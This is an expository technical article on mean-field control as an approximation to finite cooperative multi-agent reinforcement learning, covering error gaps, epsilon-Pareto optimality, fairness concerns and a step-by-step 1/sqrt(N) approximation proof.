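# Mean-field control as an approximation to finite cooperative multi-agent systems

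## The finite team and its infinite-population model

Mean-field control (MFC) is a way of choosing the behaviour of a large team of cooperating agents. The designer replaces the finite team of N agents with an infinite population of identical agents, solves the control problem for that population, and gives the resulting policy to the real team. The infinite problem is easier because the randomness of individual agents averages out, so a single controller can steer the distribution of agents over states without tracking which agent is in which state. The idea comes from statistical physics, where it was used for large systems of identical particles, and researchers now apply it to traffic, power grids and robot swarms. Because a real team is finite, the policy that is best for the infinite population may not be best for the team.

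Carmona and Laurière (2026) use a computer network as their running example in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*. Each computer is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible, which makes four states. A planner sets, for each state, the probability that a computer in that state requests a change of protection. A computer's next state depends on its current state, the request, and the share of computers in each state. Protection and infection both cost money, and the planner wants to minimize the average cost.

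### The N-agent problem

The usual formulation is the one in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020). MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act by trial and reward. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, …, each agent j = 1, …, N has a state xₜʲ from a finite set X and takes an action uₜʲ from a finite set U. The state profile **x**ₜ lists all N states, and **u**ₜ lists all N actions. Agent j then receives a reward r̃ʲ(**x**ₜ, **u**ₜ), and its next state is drawn from a probability distribution Pʲ(**x**ₜ, **u**ₜ). In this general form, both the reward and the distribution can depend on every other agent's state and action. A policy gives each agent a probability distribution over actions for every state profile.

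Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of an immediate one. A central controller chooses all the policies together so as to maximise

(1/N) Σⱼ E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃ʲ(**x**ₜ, **u**ₜ) ],

the average over the agents of their expected discounted rewards. This is the N-agent problem. No agent has a separate interest in it: a policy that leaves some agents badly off is acceptable if it raises the average.

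In principle this is an ordinary Markov decision process, a standard problem of sequential choice under chance, with one decision-maker and a very long state vector. The trouble is the length. Q-learning, the textbook method when the rules are unknown, estimates by trial the long-run value of every pair of state and action, and so has to visit every pair. For the whole team there are (|X||U|)ᴺ of them, where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions open to one agent. From a theorem of Even-Dar and Mansour, Gu and colleagues derive that Q-learning comes within ε of the true values, with probability at least 1−δ, after a number of steps polynomial in

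(|X||U|)ᴺ · (N/ε) · ln(1/(δε)).

With two states and two actions, the first factor is 4ᴺ, which is about a million for ten agents and about 10³⁰ for fifty. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also mentions this exponential growth when it introduces MFC.

### Interaction through the empirical distribution

MFC needs more structure than this. All agents must follow the same rules, and each must feel the others only through the empirical distribution, the fraction of the N agents in each state or taking each action:

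μₜᴺ(x) = (number of agents in state x at time t) / N,

νₜᴺ(u) = (number of agents taking action u at time t) / N.

The reward becomes r̃(x, μ, u, ν) and the transition rule becomes P(x, μ, u, ν), and both functions are the same for every agent. If three out of ten computers are infected, it makes no difference to the other seven which three they are. The model does not cover a network in which a machine catches infections only from its neighbours, or a team with one especially influential member.

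*Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, has a smaller example that is convenient for calculations. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action 0 keeps an agent where it is. Action 1 moves it to the other state with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. Since there are only two states, the fraction m of agents in state 1 describes the team's distribution.

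Symmetry shrinks the problem even when N is finite. Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023), in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, prove that a controller of interchangeable agents loses nothing by tracking the empirical distribution instead of the full profile. In the small example, fifty agents can be distributed over the four state-action pairs in 23,426 ways, compared with 10³⁰ combinations if the learner tracks each agent separately. The exponential factor is therefore a fair measure of how hard the problem is for naive Q-learning, but it overstates the difficulty when the agents are identical.

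Even if we count only how many computers are in each state and taking each action, a thousand computers with four states and two actions have about 2×10¹⁷ possible arrangements. Bayraktar and colleagues point out two more practical obstacles. The controller has to collect the state of every agent, and the optimal policy may require agents in the same state to behave differently. For example, if two agents are in the same place and it is best for exactly one to move, the controller has to tell them which. An infinite population removes the second obstacle because every agent can follow the same randomised rule.

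### The infinite population as a decision process

Let N grow without bound. Because all agents are alike, it is enough to follow one of them, the representative agent, together with the population distribution μₜ, which is the mean field. At each step the controller observes μₜ and issues a rule hₜ, which gives for each state x the probability hₜ(x)(u) of taking action u. The fraction of the population that takes action u is then

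ν(μ, h)(u) = Σₓ μ(x) h(x)(u),

and the next distribution is

Φ(μ, h) = Σₓ Σᵤ μ(x) h(x)(u) P(x, μ, u, ν(μ, h)).

The sum distributes the agents in each state x who choose u over the next states according to P. With infinitely many agents in each such group, the randomness averages out, and the mean field follows the deterministic recursion μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, hₜ).

In the small example, suppose that 40% of the population is in state 1, and that the rule tells everyone in state 0 to try to move and everyone in state 1 to stay. Half of the 60% succeed, so m goes from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. For a general rule, with q₀ and q₁ the probabilities of trying to move from states 0 and 1, the map is

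m′ = m(1 − 0.8q₁) + (1 − m)(0.5q₀).

Rewards average in the same way. The aggregated reward is

r(μ, h) = Σₓ Σᵤ μ(x) h(x)(u) r̃(x, μ, u, ν(μ, h)),

and the MFC problem is to choose the rules h₀, h₁, … so as to maximise Σₜ γᵗ r(μₜ, hₜ). This is again a Markov decision process, but its state is a distribution and its action is a rule for the whole population. Its optimal value v satisfies the Bellman equation

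v(μ) = sup over h of { r(μ, h) + γ v(Φ(μ, h)) }.

The best total from μ is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted best total from the population's next distribution under the rule. If rewards are bounded, applying the right-hand side to two candidate functions gives results whose largest difference is at most γ times the largest difference between the original functions. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated application converges to it.

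A table of values for a single agent's state and action is inadequate when the reward also depends on the population distribution. Gu and colleagues tested such a table in the 2019 paper by running standard Q-learning for 10,000 steps on the small example, with γ = 0.5 and a reward that depends on the agent's own state, the population mean, and the distance between the population and a fixed target. The entry for state 0 and action 0 was −4.41 when 1% of the population began in state 0, −4.56 when half did, and −4.87 when 99% did. A correct table cannot depend on the starting population, because the population is not one of its arguments.

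Including the distribution creates a new difficulty, because distributions form a continuum. In the 2020 paper, Gu and colleagues cover the pairs (μ, h) with a grid of width ε, and the number of grid points grows as (1/ε) to the power |X||U| − 1. For the computer network, the exponent is 7. The grid's size doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it grows exponentially with |X||U|, the number of state-action pairs for one agent. MFC is therefore useful when the team is large and each agent has few states and actions.

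### Why the two models should agree

The reason is the law of large numbers. In the small example, with N agents and 40% of them in state 1, the rule used above moves each of the 0.6N agents in state 0 to state 1 independently with probability 1/2. The new fraction in state 1 has mean 0.7, which matches the mean-field prediction, and standard deviation √(0.15/N). That is 0.12 for ten agents and a tenth of that, 0.012, for a thousand.

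To say this for distributions in general one needs a distance between them. The l1 distance adds up the differences state by state:

‖μ − μ′‖₁ = Σₓ |μ(x) − μ′(x)|.

If one population has 30% in state 0 and 70% in state 1, and another has 40% and 60%, the l1 distance between them is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, twice the fraction that would have to change state to turn one into the other. The largest possible l1 distance is 2. Some papers instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If all different states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is half the l1 distance.

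A small error in the distribution does little harm only if rewards and transitions respond to it mildly. The standard way to require this is Lipschitz continuity: a function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(μ) − f(μ′)| ≤ L ‖μ − μ′‖₁ for all μ and μ′.

With two states, the reward f = m is Lipschitz with L = 1/2, because a change of 0.1 in m is an l1 distance of 0.2. The penalty −10|m − 0.6| has L = 5. A reward of 1 that the team receives only when m is at least 0.6 has no finite L, because arbitrarily close distributions on either side of the threshold differ in reward by 1. Gu and colleagues assume that r̃ is bounded and that r̃ and P are both Lipschitz in the state and action distributions. They find that the map Φ is then Lipschitz with constant 2L_P + 1, where L_P is the constant of the transition rule P. In the small example, the chances of moving do not depend on the population,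 so L_P = 0 and the constant is 1. The formula for m′ confirms this, because under a common rule the gap between two populations is multiplied at each step by 1 − 0.8q₁ − 0.5q₀, which lies between −0.3 and 1, so the gap never widens.

Probabilists call the convergence of the finite system to its mean-field model propagation of chaos. In Carmona and Laurière's version, the finite and infinite systems follow the same fixed policy and use the same random draws. Under continuity assumptions, each agent's state and the empirical distribution converge, at every fixed time, to their mean-field counterparts as the number of agents grows. If the cost function is also bounded and continuous, the expected discounted cost converges too.

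The policy is fixed in that argument, but an optimising controller can choose a different policy for each N, including one that exploits the finite-team effects that averaging removes. Showing that the two models agree for each fixed policy therefore does not show that they agree at the optimum.

### The difference from mean-field games

Mean-field games use the same infinite population for agents who compete. *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle, 2012) describes the difference as one in the order of the steps. In a game, one fixes the population's path, finds a single agent's best response, and then looks for a path that those best responses reproduce. In MFC, all agents share a strategy, so changing it moves the mean field, and the optimiser has to account for that effect, as *Mean Field Games and Applications* (2020) also stresses.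 A choice between two roads shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a wide road always takes one hour and a narrow one takes m hours when a fraction m of drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone travels for an hour. A planner minimises the average travel time, m² + (1 − m), by sending half the drivers each way, which reduces it to 45 minutes.

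### From McKean-Vlasov dynamics to learning agents

The representative agent follows a McKean-Vlasov process, a random process whose law of motion depends on its own probability distribution. Henry McKean studied such processes in the 1960s, building on Mark Kac's work on propagation of chaos, but work on controlling them came much later. In 2012, Carmona and colleagues still described the control problem as "not understood in general". *Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations and Controlled McKean Vlasov Dynamics* (Carmona and Delarue, 2013) then gave sufficient conditions for an optimal control to exist. *Dynamic programming for optimal control of stochastic McKean-Vlasov dynamics* (2016) treated the case with common noise, which is randomness that affects all agents at once and so does not average out.

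Most of this work treated the link to finite teams as a heuristic. Lacker (2016), in *Limit theory for controlled McKean-Vlasov dynamics*, proved that under modest conditions one can optimise and take the limit in either order, which he noted is not obvious for controlled systems. As the team grows, every limit point of the empirical distributions of near-optimal finite systems is an optimal solution of the limit problem, and every optimal solution arises in this way. His proof uses compactness, so it gives convergence but no rate, and it covers continuous time without common noise.

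Reinforcement learning researchers took up the discrete-time version with finite sets of states and actions, and they needed explicit error bounds. Gu and colleagues (2020) proved one of order 1/√N. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and two co-authors, 2021) extended the approach to teams with several classes of agents. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) proves convergence, with rates, for agents whose common state is hidden from them.

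Let π* be an optimal policy for the MFC problem, so that π*ₜ(x, μ) gives the action probabilities of an agent in state x when the population distribution is μ. Suppose N agents follow π*, each using the empirical distribution μₜᴺ in place of μ. The question is how far their average expected discounted reward falls below the best that the same N agents could achieve, from the same starting states, with any policy in a stated benchmark class. We also want to know how this gap depends on N, γ and the Lipschitz constants.

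## What "near-optimal" and "approximately Pareto optimal" mean

Papers on MFC state their guarantees in several forms, and a bound in one form does not always imply a bound in another. Let J_N(π) be the average expected discounted reward of N agents who follow the policy π, and let J(π) be the value of the same policy in the infinite model, starting from the same state distribution. Let V_N be the highest value of J_N over a set of N-agent policies, called the benchmark class. Let V = J(π*) be the optimal value of the infinite model, where π* is an optimal policy for that model.

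### Three gaps

The evaluation gap of a policy π is |J_N(π) − J(π)|, the error in using the infinite model to predict how well N agents will do under π. The value gap is |V_N − V|, the error in using the infinite model to predict the best that N agents could do. The policy gap is V_N − J_N(π*), what the team loses by following π* instead of its own best policy. A small value gap may be enough for deciding whether a large team is worth building, but running the team on π* calls for a small policy gap.

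Proofs usually start with the evaluation gap. Suppose that it is at most ε for every policy in some class, and that the class contains both π* and the team's own best policy, π_N. Then

V_N = J_N(π_N) ≤ J(π_N) + ε ≤ J(π*) + ε = V + ε.

The first inequality is the evaluation bound applied to π_N, and the second holds because π* is optimal in the infinite model. In the other direction,

V = J(π*) ≤ J_N(π*) + ε ≤ V_N + ε,

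because π_N is the best policy for the team. So the value gap is at most ε. Combining V_N ≤ V + ε with V ≤ J_N(π*) + ε gives V_N ≤ J_N(π*) + 2ε, so the policy gap is at most 2ε. If no policy attains the maximum, the same argument works with policies that come arbitrarily close to it.

The factor of two is unavoidable if the evaluation bound is all we know. Suppose policies A and B are both worth 10 in the infinite model and the solver returns A. For the real team, A is worth 9.9 and B is worth 10.1. The evaluation gaps and the value gap are all 0.1, but the team loses 0.2 by using A.

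The bound has to hold for every policy in the class because π_N is unknown. Simulating the real team under π* would estimate J_N(π*) to any desired accuracy, but it would not show how much better another policy might do.

The main approximation theorem of Gu and colleagues gives a uniform bound of this kind. Under conditions on the Lipschitz constants and the discount factor, the evaluation gap is at most C/√N for every admissible policy, where C does not depend on N. Carmona and Laurière also describe the theorem as a bound on the difference between policy values. Gu and colleagues then bound the value gap by the two-sided argument above, also assuming that both problems have optimal policies that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The policy gap is then at most 2C/√N, so 4C²/ε² agents are enough to reduce it to at most ε, and halving ε quadruples this number. If the solver only comes within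 ε₂ of the MFC optimum, the bound increases by ε₂.

Whether ε is useful depends on the range of possible rewards. If each reward lies between −R and R, an agent's discounted total lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ). Every policy is therefore within 2R/(1−γ) of the best one, so a larger bound is uninformative. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes this point about mean-field games, where the error also shrinks as 1/√N. Most multi-agent benchmarks have two to twenty-five agents, and at that size the error bound is as large as the payoff range. The same caution applies to a cooperative bound of C/√N, which is still 0.2C at N = 25.

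### A team that has to split evenly

A one-step problem shows how much the gaps can differ. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, and the team's penalty is |F − 1/2|, where F is the fraction choosing 1. In the infinite population, if everyone chooses 1 with probability q, then F is exactly q. The MFC solution is therefore q = 1/2, which gives a penalty of zero.

A finite number of coin tosses rarely splits evenly. For even N, the expected penalty is the number of ways to pick N/2 agents out of N, divided by 2ᴺ⁺¹, which is close to 1/√(2πN). The penalty is 0.25 for two agents, about 0.040 for a hundred, which is the evaluation gap of the coin toss at N = 100, and about 0.004 for ten thousand.

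A controller who can address the agents individually does better by telling agents 1 to 50 to choose 0 and the other fifty to choose 1. The penalty is then zero, which is also the optimal value of the infinite model. So the value gap is zero, but the infinite model's policy falls short of the team's best result, with a policy gap of 0.040.

Now let the benchmark class contain only identical independent policies, in which every agent chooses 1 with the same probability q. The expected penalty is convex in q and symmetric about q = 1/2, so its minimum is there. The fair coin is therefore the best policy in this class, and the two figures swap.

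| Benchmark class, N = 100 | Lowest expected penalty | Evaluation gap of the coin toss | Value gap | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any assignment of choices to agents | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Identical independent policies | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

The swap follows from an identity that holds for every benchmark class:

V_N − J_N(π*) = (V_N − V) + (J(π*) − J_N(π*)).

The left-hand side is the policy gap, and the right-hand side is the sum of the signed value gap and the signed evaluation gap of π*. In the first row of the table the sum is 0 + 0.040, and in the second it is −0.040 + 0.040. A small value gap therefore guarantees a small policy gap only if the evaluation gap of π* is also small. The identity also covers policies such as "agents 1 to 50 choose 0". The 2ε argument does not directly apply to these policies, because they have no counterpart in a model where everyone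 follows one rule.

The coin toss does worse because a common rule cannot give the agents different roles. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024) give a similar two-agent example in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*. Both agents start in state 1, each chooses its next state, and the cost in each of two periods is the squared distance from an even split. The first-period cost is 0.5 whatever they do. If one agent moves and the other stays, the second-period cost is zero. The best identical rule is a fair coin, which leaves the agents together half the time and raises the expected total cost from 0.5 to 0.75.

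When every agent must follow the same rule, randomising can still be best, as Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023) also show with a simple example in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*. In the balance problem, an identical deterministic rule sends all the agents to the same side, for a penalty of 0.5. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) gives an example where randomising can be worse. Ten robots each choose from three actions and earn a reward of 1 if they all take the first one. They can earn more only if different robots take different actions. If the extra reward is small enough, the best common strategy is for all ten to take the first action, because trying to reach the better outcome by chance lowers the expected reward.

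Benchmark classes vary across the MFC literature, so "near-optimal" in one paper can be a weaker claim than in another.

### The two definitions of ε-Pareto optimality

Several MFC papers call a policy with a small policy gap "approximately Pareto optimal". For Gu and colleagues, a policy π^ε is ε-Pareto optimal if

J_N(π^ε) ≥ sup over π of J_N(π) − ε.

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in a theorem about agents who interact through a dense graph. They apply it to a list of policies (π¹*, …, πᴺ*), one for each agent, that satisfies

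J_N(π¹*, …, πᴺ*) ≥ sup over (π¹, …, πᴺ) of J_N(π¹, …, πᴺ) − ε.

In both cases J_N is the average over the agents, and the policy must come within ε of the best average in a benchmark class, but the classes differ. Gu and colleagues maximise over policies that all the agents share, in which an agent reacts to its own state and to the empirical distribution. Hu and colleagues maximise over N separate local policies, so agents in the same state may follow different rules, but no agent reacts to the empirical distribution. With a hundred agents in the balance problem, the coin toss meets the first definition with ε = 0 but meets the second only if ε is at least about 0.040, because separate policies can assign fifty agents to each side.

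In economics, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes some agent better off without making another worse off. A policy that maximises the average reward is Pareto optimal, since an alternative that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the average, but a Pareto optimal policy need not maximise the average. Suppose a two-agent team can choose among three policies, with expected rewards of (10, 0), (6, 3) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto optimal in the economic sense, because moving from any of them to another hurts one agent. Their averages are 5, 4.5 and 4. In the sense used by Gu and by Hu, which depends on the average, only the first is 0-Pareto optimal, the second needs ε ≥ 0.5 and the third needs ε ≥ 1.

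At ε = 0, the MFC definition is thus stricter than the ordinary one. For positive ε, neither definition implies the other, because it may still be possible to improve a policy within ε of the best average for some agents without hurting any others.

### What an ε-bound on the average allows

Let vʲ(π) be agent j's expected discounted reward, so that J_N is the average of the vʲ. If π is ε-Pareto optimal in the MFC sense, no alternative π′ in the benchmark class can raise every agent's reward by more than ε, because the average would then also rise by more than ε, which contradicts the definition. The definition also rules out alternatives that hurt some agents if the total gains exceed the total losses by more than Nε.

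Suppose an alternative to π raises one agent's reward by Nε and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises by ε, so π still qualifies as near-optimal even though one agent can forgo up to Nε. If ε = 1/√N, the total reward forgone can reach Nε = √N, which grows with the team even as the average loss shrinks. With 10,000 agents, ε is 0.01 and the total is 100 reward units. With a million agents, the total is 1,000.

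Bounded rewards limit how much of this slack can fall on one agent. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the best and worst possible discounted totals are 20 units apart. With 10,000 agents and a slack of 100 units, five agents could each lose the full 20 units. With a million agents, the slack is 1,000 units and fifty agents could lose that much. That is ten times as many agents, but their share of the population falls from 0.05% to 0.005%.

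A shared policy prevents such neglect if all the agents start in the same state, because by symmetry their expected rewards are then equal. But agents that start in different states can have very different expected rewards. Suppose that one computer out of 10,000 starts in a state that no other computer is in, and that the policy handles this state badly, so that this computer loses 5 units of reward and the rest lose nothing. The average reward drops by only 0.0005, and an approximate solver could easily leave an error of that size uncorrected.

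### Fairness, risk and incentives

Even at ε = 0, maximizing the average is only one way to choose among Pareto optimal policies. It adds up the agents' rewards with equal weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the three policies above would score 4, 4.2 and 4, so the team would choose (6, 3).

Economists and reinforcement learning researchers have other criteria for this choice. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works with a family known as α-fairness, which for positive rewards scores a policy by

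((1/N) Σⱼ (vʲ)^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0 this is the average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, a form of Nash welfare, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the reward of the worst-off agent. The average is highest at (10, 0), the geometric mean at (6, 3) and the worst-off agent's reward at (4, 4). An MFC guarantee concerns the average, so a policy that satisfies it may leave one agent with nothing.

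*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats fairness as a combination of efficiency, impartiality and equity. The average is efficient, and it is impartial because it stays the same when agents trade places. But it is not equitable, because moving a unit from the worst-off agent to the best-off one also leaves it unchanged. Maximising the minimum can be inefficient, as an example in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows. One agent earns 1 under either action, and the other earns 1 under action a and 2 under action b. The minimum is 1 in both cases, so the criterion ranks the two actions equally, although b is better for one agent and worse for nobody.

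Because vʲ is an expectation over possible runs, a policy can also look fair when individual runs are not. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one policy gives the whole reward of 1 to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher average and looks fair because both users expect 0.5, but in every run one of them gets nothing.

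An expected value can also obscure rare disasters. Suppose the best policy earns every agent 10, and another earns everyone 10 except in one run out of a thousand, when everyone gets 0. The second policy averages 9.99, so it is ε-Pareto optimal for ε = 0.01. In the balance problem with a hundred agents, the expected penalty is 0.040, but about 6% of runs end in a 60–40 split or worse. Gu and colleagues leave extensions such as risk-sensitive control to future work.

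A high average also doesn't give the agents a reason to comply. In the example of the two roads, the planner's even split leaves the narrow road half an hour faster, so anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) defines the Price of Instability as the most that a representative agent can save by departing from the planner's rule while everyone else obeys it. If the rule is to toss a coin between the roads, a driver expects 45 minutes and could have 30, so the Price of Instability is 15 minutes. In the paper's continuous-time model, when a fixed proportion of the population deviates, the deviators end up with a lower cost than they had at the social optimum, which is the familiar free-rider problem.

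### Teams with one shared objective

These objections assume that each agent's reward matters separately to someone. In many systems where engineers use MFC, it does not. Sanjari and colleagues define a team as decision-makers who act together to optimise a common cost. For example, a warehouse robot has no claim to a fair share of the parcels, so it is not unfair to leave it idle if the fleet then delivers more.

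The defence becomes exact in a common-payoff game, which *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* defines as one where all agents receive the same payoff from every combination of actions. Any N-agent problem takes this form if the designer gives each agent the team's average reward. An alternative then raises every agent's payoff by more than ε exactly when it raises the average by more than ε, so the agent-by-agent condition and the MFC definition coincide. No agent can forgo Nε, because each agent's payoff is the average.

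The incentive problem also goes away. The same paper proves that a locally optimal common strategy in such a team is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by deviating alone. In the balance problem, for example, if one agent out of a hundred always chooses 1 while the other ninety-nine toss their coins, the expected penalty of 0.040 does not change at all, and only several agents acting together can reduce it.

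For a team with a common payoff, the average is the right target, and a total shortfall of √N is usually harmless. If 10,000 robots deliver 50 parcels each, a shortfall of 100 parcels is 0.02% of the total. But 100 extra collisions or injuries would matter, because the absolute number is important in those cases.

The defence is weaker for traffic and power grids, where the agents serve different people. A designer can partly address this concern with a reward r̃ that penalises a population in which many agents are in a bad state. But r̃ depends only on the current states and actions. To penalise inequality in what the agents have accumulated over time, the designer would have to include each agent's running total in its state. This would enlarge the state space, which has to stay small in MFC.

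## The approximation argument for identical agents, step by step

The C/√N bound on the evaluation gap comes from a theorem by Gu and colleagues. Their proof compares N agents with the infinite population under the same policy. It bounds how much further apart the two distributions can move in one step, then adds up the resulting differences in reward.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem applies to the model described earlier, which has finite state and action sets and identical agents that interact only through the empirical distributions. All N agents share one policy π. An agent in state x draws its action from πₜ(x, μₜᴺ), independently of the other agents' draws. The theorem has four further conditions.

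- The reward is bounded, |r̃| ≤ R, and Lipschitz in the population: |r̃(x, μ, u, ν) − r̃(x, μ′, u, ν′)| ≤ L_r (‖μ − μ′‖₁ + ‖ν − ν′‖₁).
- The transition rule is Lipschitz in the population: ‖P(x, μ, u, ν) − P(x, μ′, u, ν′)‖₁ ≤ L_P (‖μ − μ′‖₁ + ‖ν − ν′‖₁).
- Policies are Lipschitz in the state distribution: ‖πₜ(x, μ) − πₜ(x, μ′)‖₁ ≤ L_Π ‖μ − μ′‖₁, with the same L_Π for every admissible policy, state and time.
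- The discount factor satisfies γS < 1, where S = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π).

The Lipschitz conditions limit how sharply functions such as the reward can change with the population distribution, but not how sharply they can change with an agent's own state. A computer's reward may therefore drop from 1 to −1 as soon as it becomes infected.

Under these conditions there is a constant C such that, for every N and every starting profile,

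sup over π of |J_N(π) − J(π)| ≤ C/√N.

C depends on R, L_r, L_P, L_Π, γ and the sizes of X and U. The infinite model starts from the exact empirical distribution of the N agents, so the two systems agree at time 0. If the designer knew only the distribution from which the starting states were drawn, there would also be an error at time 0.

If both problems have optimal policies that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, a corollary bounds the value gap by C/√N, with the same C. The benchmark class contains only shared policies with Lipschitz constant L_Π, so it excludes any policy that changes more sharply with the population.

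### Four sources of error in one step

Let δₜ be the expected l1 distance between μₜᴺ and μₜ, at its largest over the admissible policies. To bound δₜ₊₁ in terms of δₜ, Gu and colleagues place three intermediate distributions between the team's next distribution, μₜ₊₁ᴺ, and the infinite population's, μₜ₊₁:

- A is the expected next distribution of the team once all the agents have drawn their actions.
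- B is the same average, except that the transition rule receives the expected action distribution ν̃ₜ instead of the actual one, νₜᴺ.
- D is Φ(μₜᴺ, πₜ), the next distribution of an infinite population that starts where the team is now.

The triangle inequality then gives

‖μₜ₊₁ᴺ − μₜ₊₁‖₁ ≤ ‖μₜ₊₁ᴺ − A‖₁ + ‖A − B‖₁ + ‖B − D‖₁ + ‖D − μₜ₊₁‖₁.

The two-state example shows what these are. Suppose 40 of 100 agents are in state 1, while the infinite model has drifted slightly and has 42% there. Under the rule, agents in state 1 stay and each agent in state 0 tries to move with probability 1/2. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. On average, 30 of the 60 agents in state 0 would try and 15 would succeed, so D has 55% in state 1. If 34 actually try, 17 should succeed on average, so A has 57%. If 20 do succeed, the team ends at 60%, while the infinite population goes from 42% to 56.5%. B equals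 A here because an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on how many others try. If the movers got in each other's way, the four extra attempts would lower everyone's chances, and A and B would differ.

The first term, ‖μₜ₊₁ᴺ − A‖₁, comes from the sampling of next states. Given the states and actions at time t, each agent draws its next state independently from its own distribution, so the average of the N draws is close to its expectation. The proof bounds the expected distance by √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N).

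The second term, ‖A − B‖₁, measures the effect of the sampled actions on all agents' transitions. The Lipschitz condition on P implies that replacing νₜᴺ by ν̃ₜ changes each agent's transition probabilities by at most L_P‖νₜᴺ − ν̃ₜ‖₁. Because the agents draw their actions independently once their states are fixed, νₜᴺ is close to ν̃ₜ, and the term is at most L_P√(8 ln 2 · |U|/N) in expectation.

The third term, ‖B − D‖₁, is the direct effect of sampling actions, such as getting thirty-four attempts instead of thirty. In B, agent j contributes the transition probabilities for the action it drew, and in D it contributes their average over the actions it could have drawn. Since B uses ν̃ₜ, which depends only on the states, each contribution depends on only one agent's action, and the N contributions are independent. If B used νₜᴺ instead, every contribution would depend on every agent's action,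 which is why the proof handles the second term separately. The bound is again √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N).

The fourth term, ‖D − μₜ₊₁‖₁, is the error carried over from the previous step. It involves no new randomness, because both distributions come from applying the same map Φ to different starting points. In the constant 2L_P + 1 of Φ, the 1 comes from the difference in the present distribution, which carries over directly. One L_P bounds how much each agent's transition probabilities change with the state distribution, and the other bounds how much they change with the action distribution. The policy also changes, because it takes the distribution as an input, and the Lipschitz condition on policies limits this change to L_Π. Altogether the term is at most Sδₜ.

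Writing D as Φ(μₜᴺ, πₜ) relies on the assumption that agents are identical. For identical agents, the average over the hundred depends only on how many are in each state, so the infinite model can start from μₜᴺ without tracking which agent is in which state.

### Why the draws average out

All three sampling bounds depend on conditional independence. Mondal and Agarwal observe that the actions are independent given the states, and that the next states are independent given the states and actions. This is enough because the proof takes one step at a time and conditions on the present, and within a step each agent draws separately. The agents are still not independent overall, since they have reacted to the same empirical distribution at every earlier step. A power cut that hits every computer at once would break the conditional independence, and Carmona and Laurière note that such common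 randomness can keep even an infinite population correlated.

To turn independence into a bound, the proof writes the l1 distance between two distributions p and q on X as a maximum,

‖p − q‖₁ = max over f of Σₓ f(x)(p(x) − q(x)),

where f labels each state +1 or −1. The best labelling puts +1 wherever p is larger. For any one labelling, the sum is an average of N independent terms with mean zero, so it is typically of order 1/√N. These averages are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with a suitable variance; Gu and colleagues use 4/N. The expected maximum of M such variables is at most √(2 · (4/N) · ln M). There are 2^|X| labellings, and since ln 2^|X| = |X| ln 2, the bound becomes √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N). The same argument with labels on the actions gives √(8 ln 2 · |U|/N).

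The maximum has to be taken inside the expectation, since the worst labelling changes with the draw. The original version of the proof took it outside and obtained a bound of √(8/N) for the actions, regardless of how many there were. Mondal and Agarwal found the mistake and gave a counterexample in which 200 agents in a single state choose uniformly among 32 actions. The expected distance between the actual and intended action distributions is 0.3147, which exceeds the bound of √(8/200) = 0.2. The old bound holds for any single labelling of the actions, but the distance sums the absolute values of all 32 small errors, so it grows with the number of actions.

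Gu and colleagues corrected the proof and thank Mondal and Agarwal for spotting the error. The rate is still 1/√N, but the constant gains a factor of order √|X| + √|U|. In the counterexample, the corrected bound is 0.94, three times the true error. Mondal and Agarwal's bound for the same quantity, √(|U|/N), is 0.4.

### From one step to a discounted total

Adding the four bounds gives the recursion

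δₜ₊₁ ≤ Sδₜ + a/√N, with a = √(8 ln 2) (2√|X| + L_P√|U|).

Each step multiplies the old error by at most S and adds a new one of at most a/√N. Since δ₀ = 0, the solution for S > 1 is

δₜ ≤ (a/√N) · (Sᵗ − 1)/(S − 1).

At any fixed time the distance therefore shrinks like 1/√N, but the bound grows geometrically with t.

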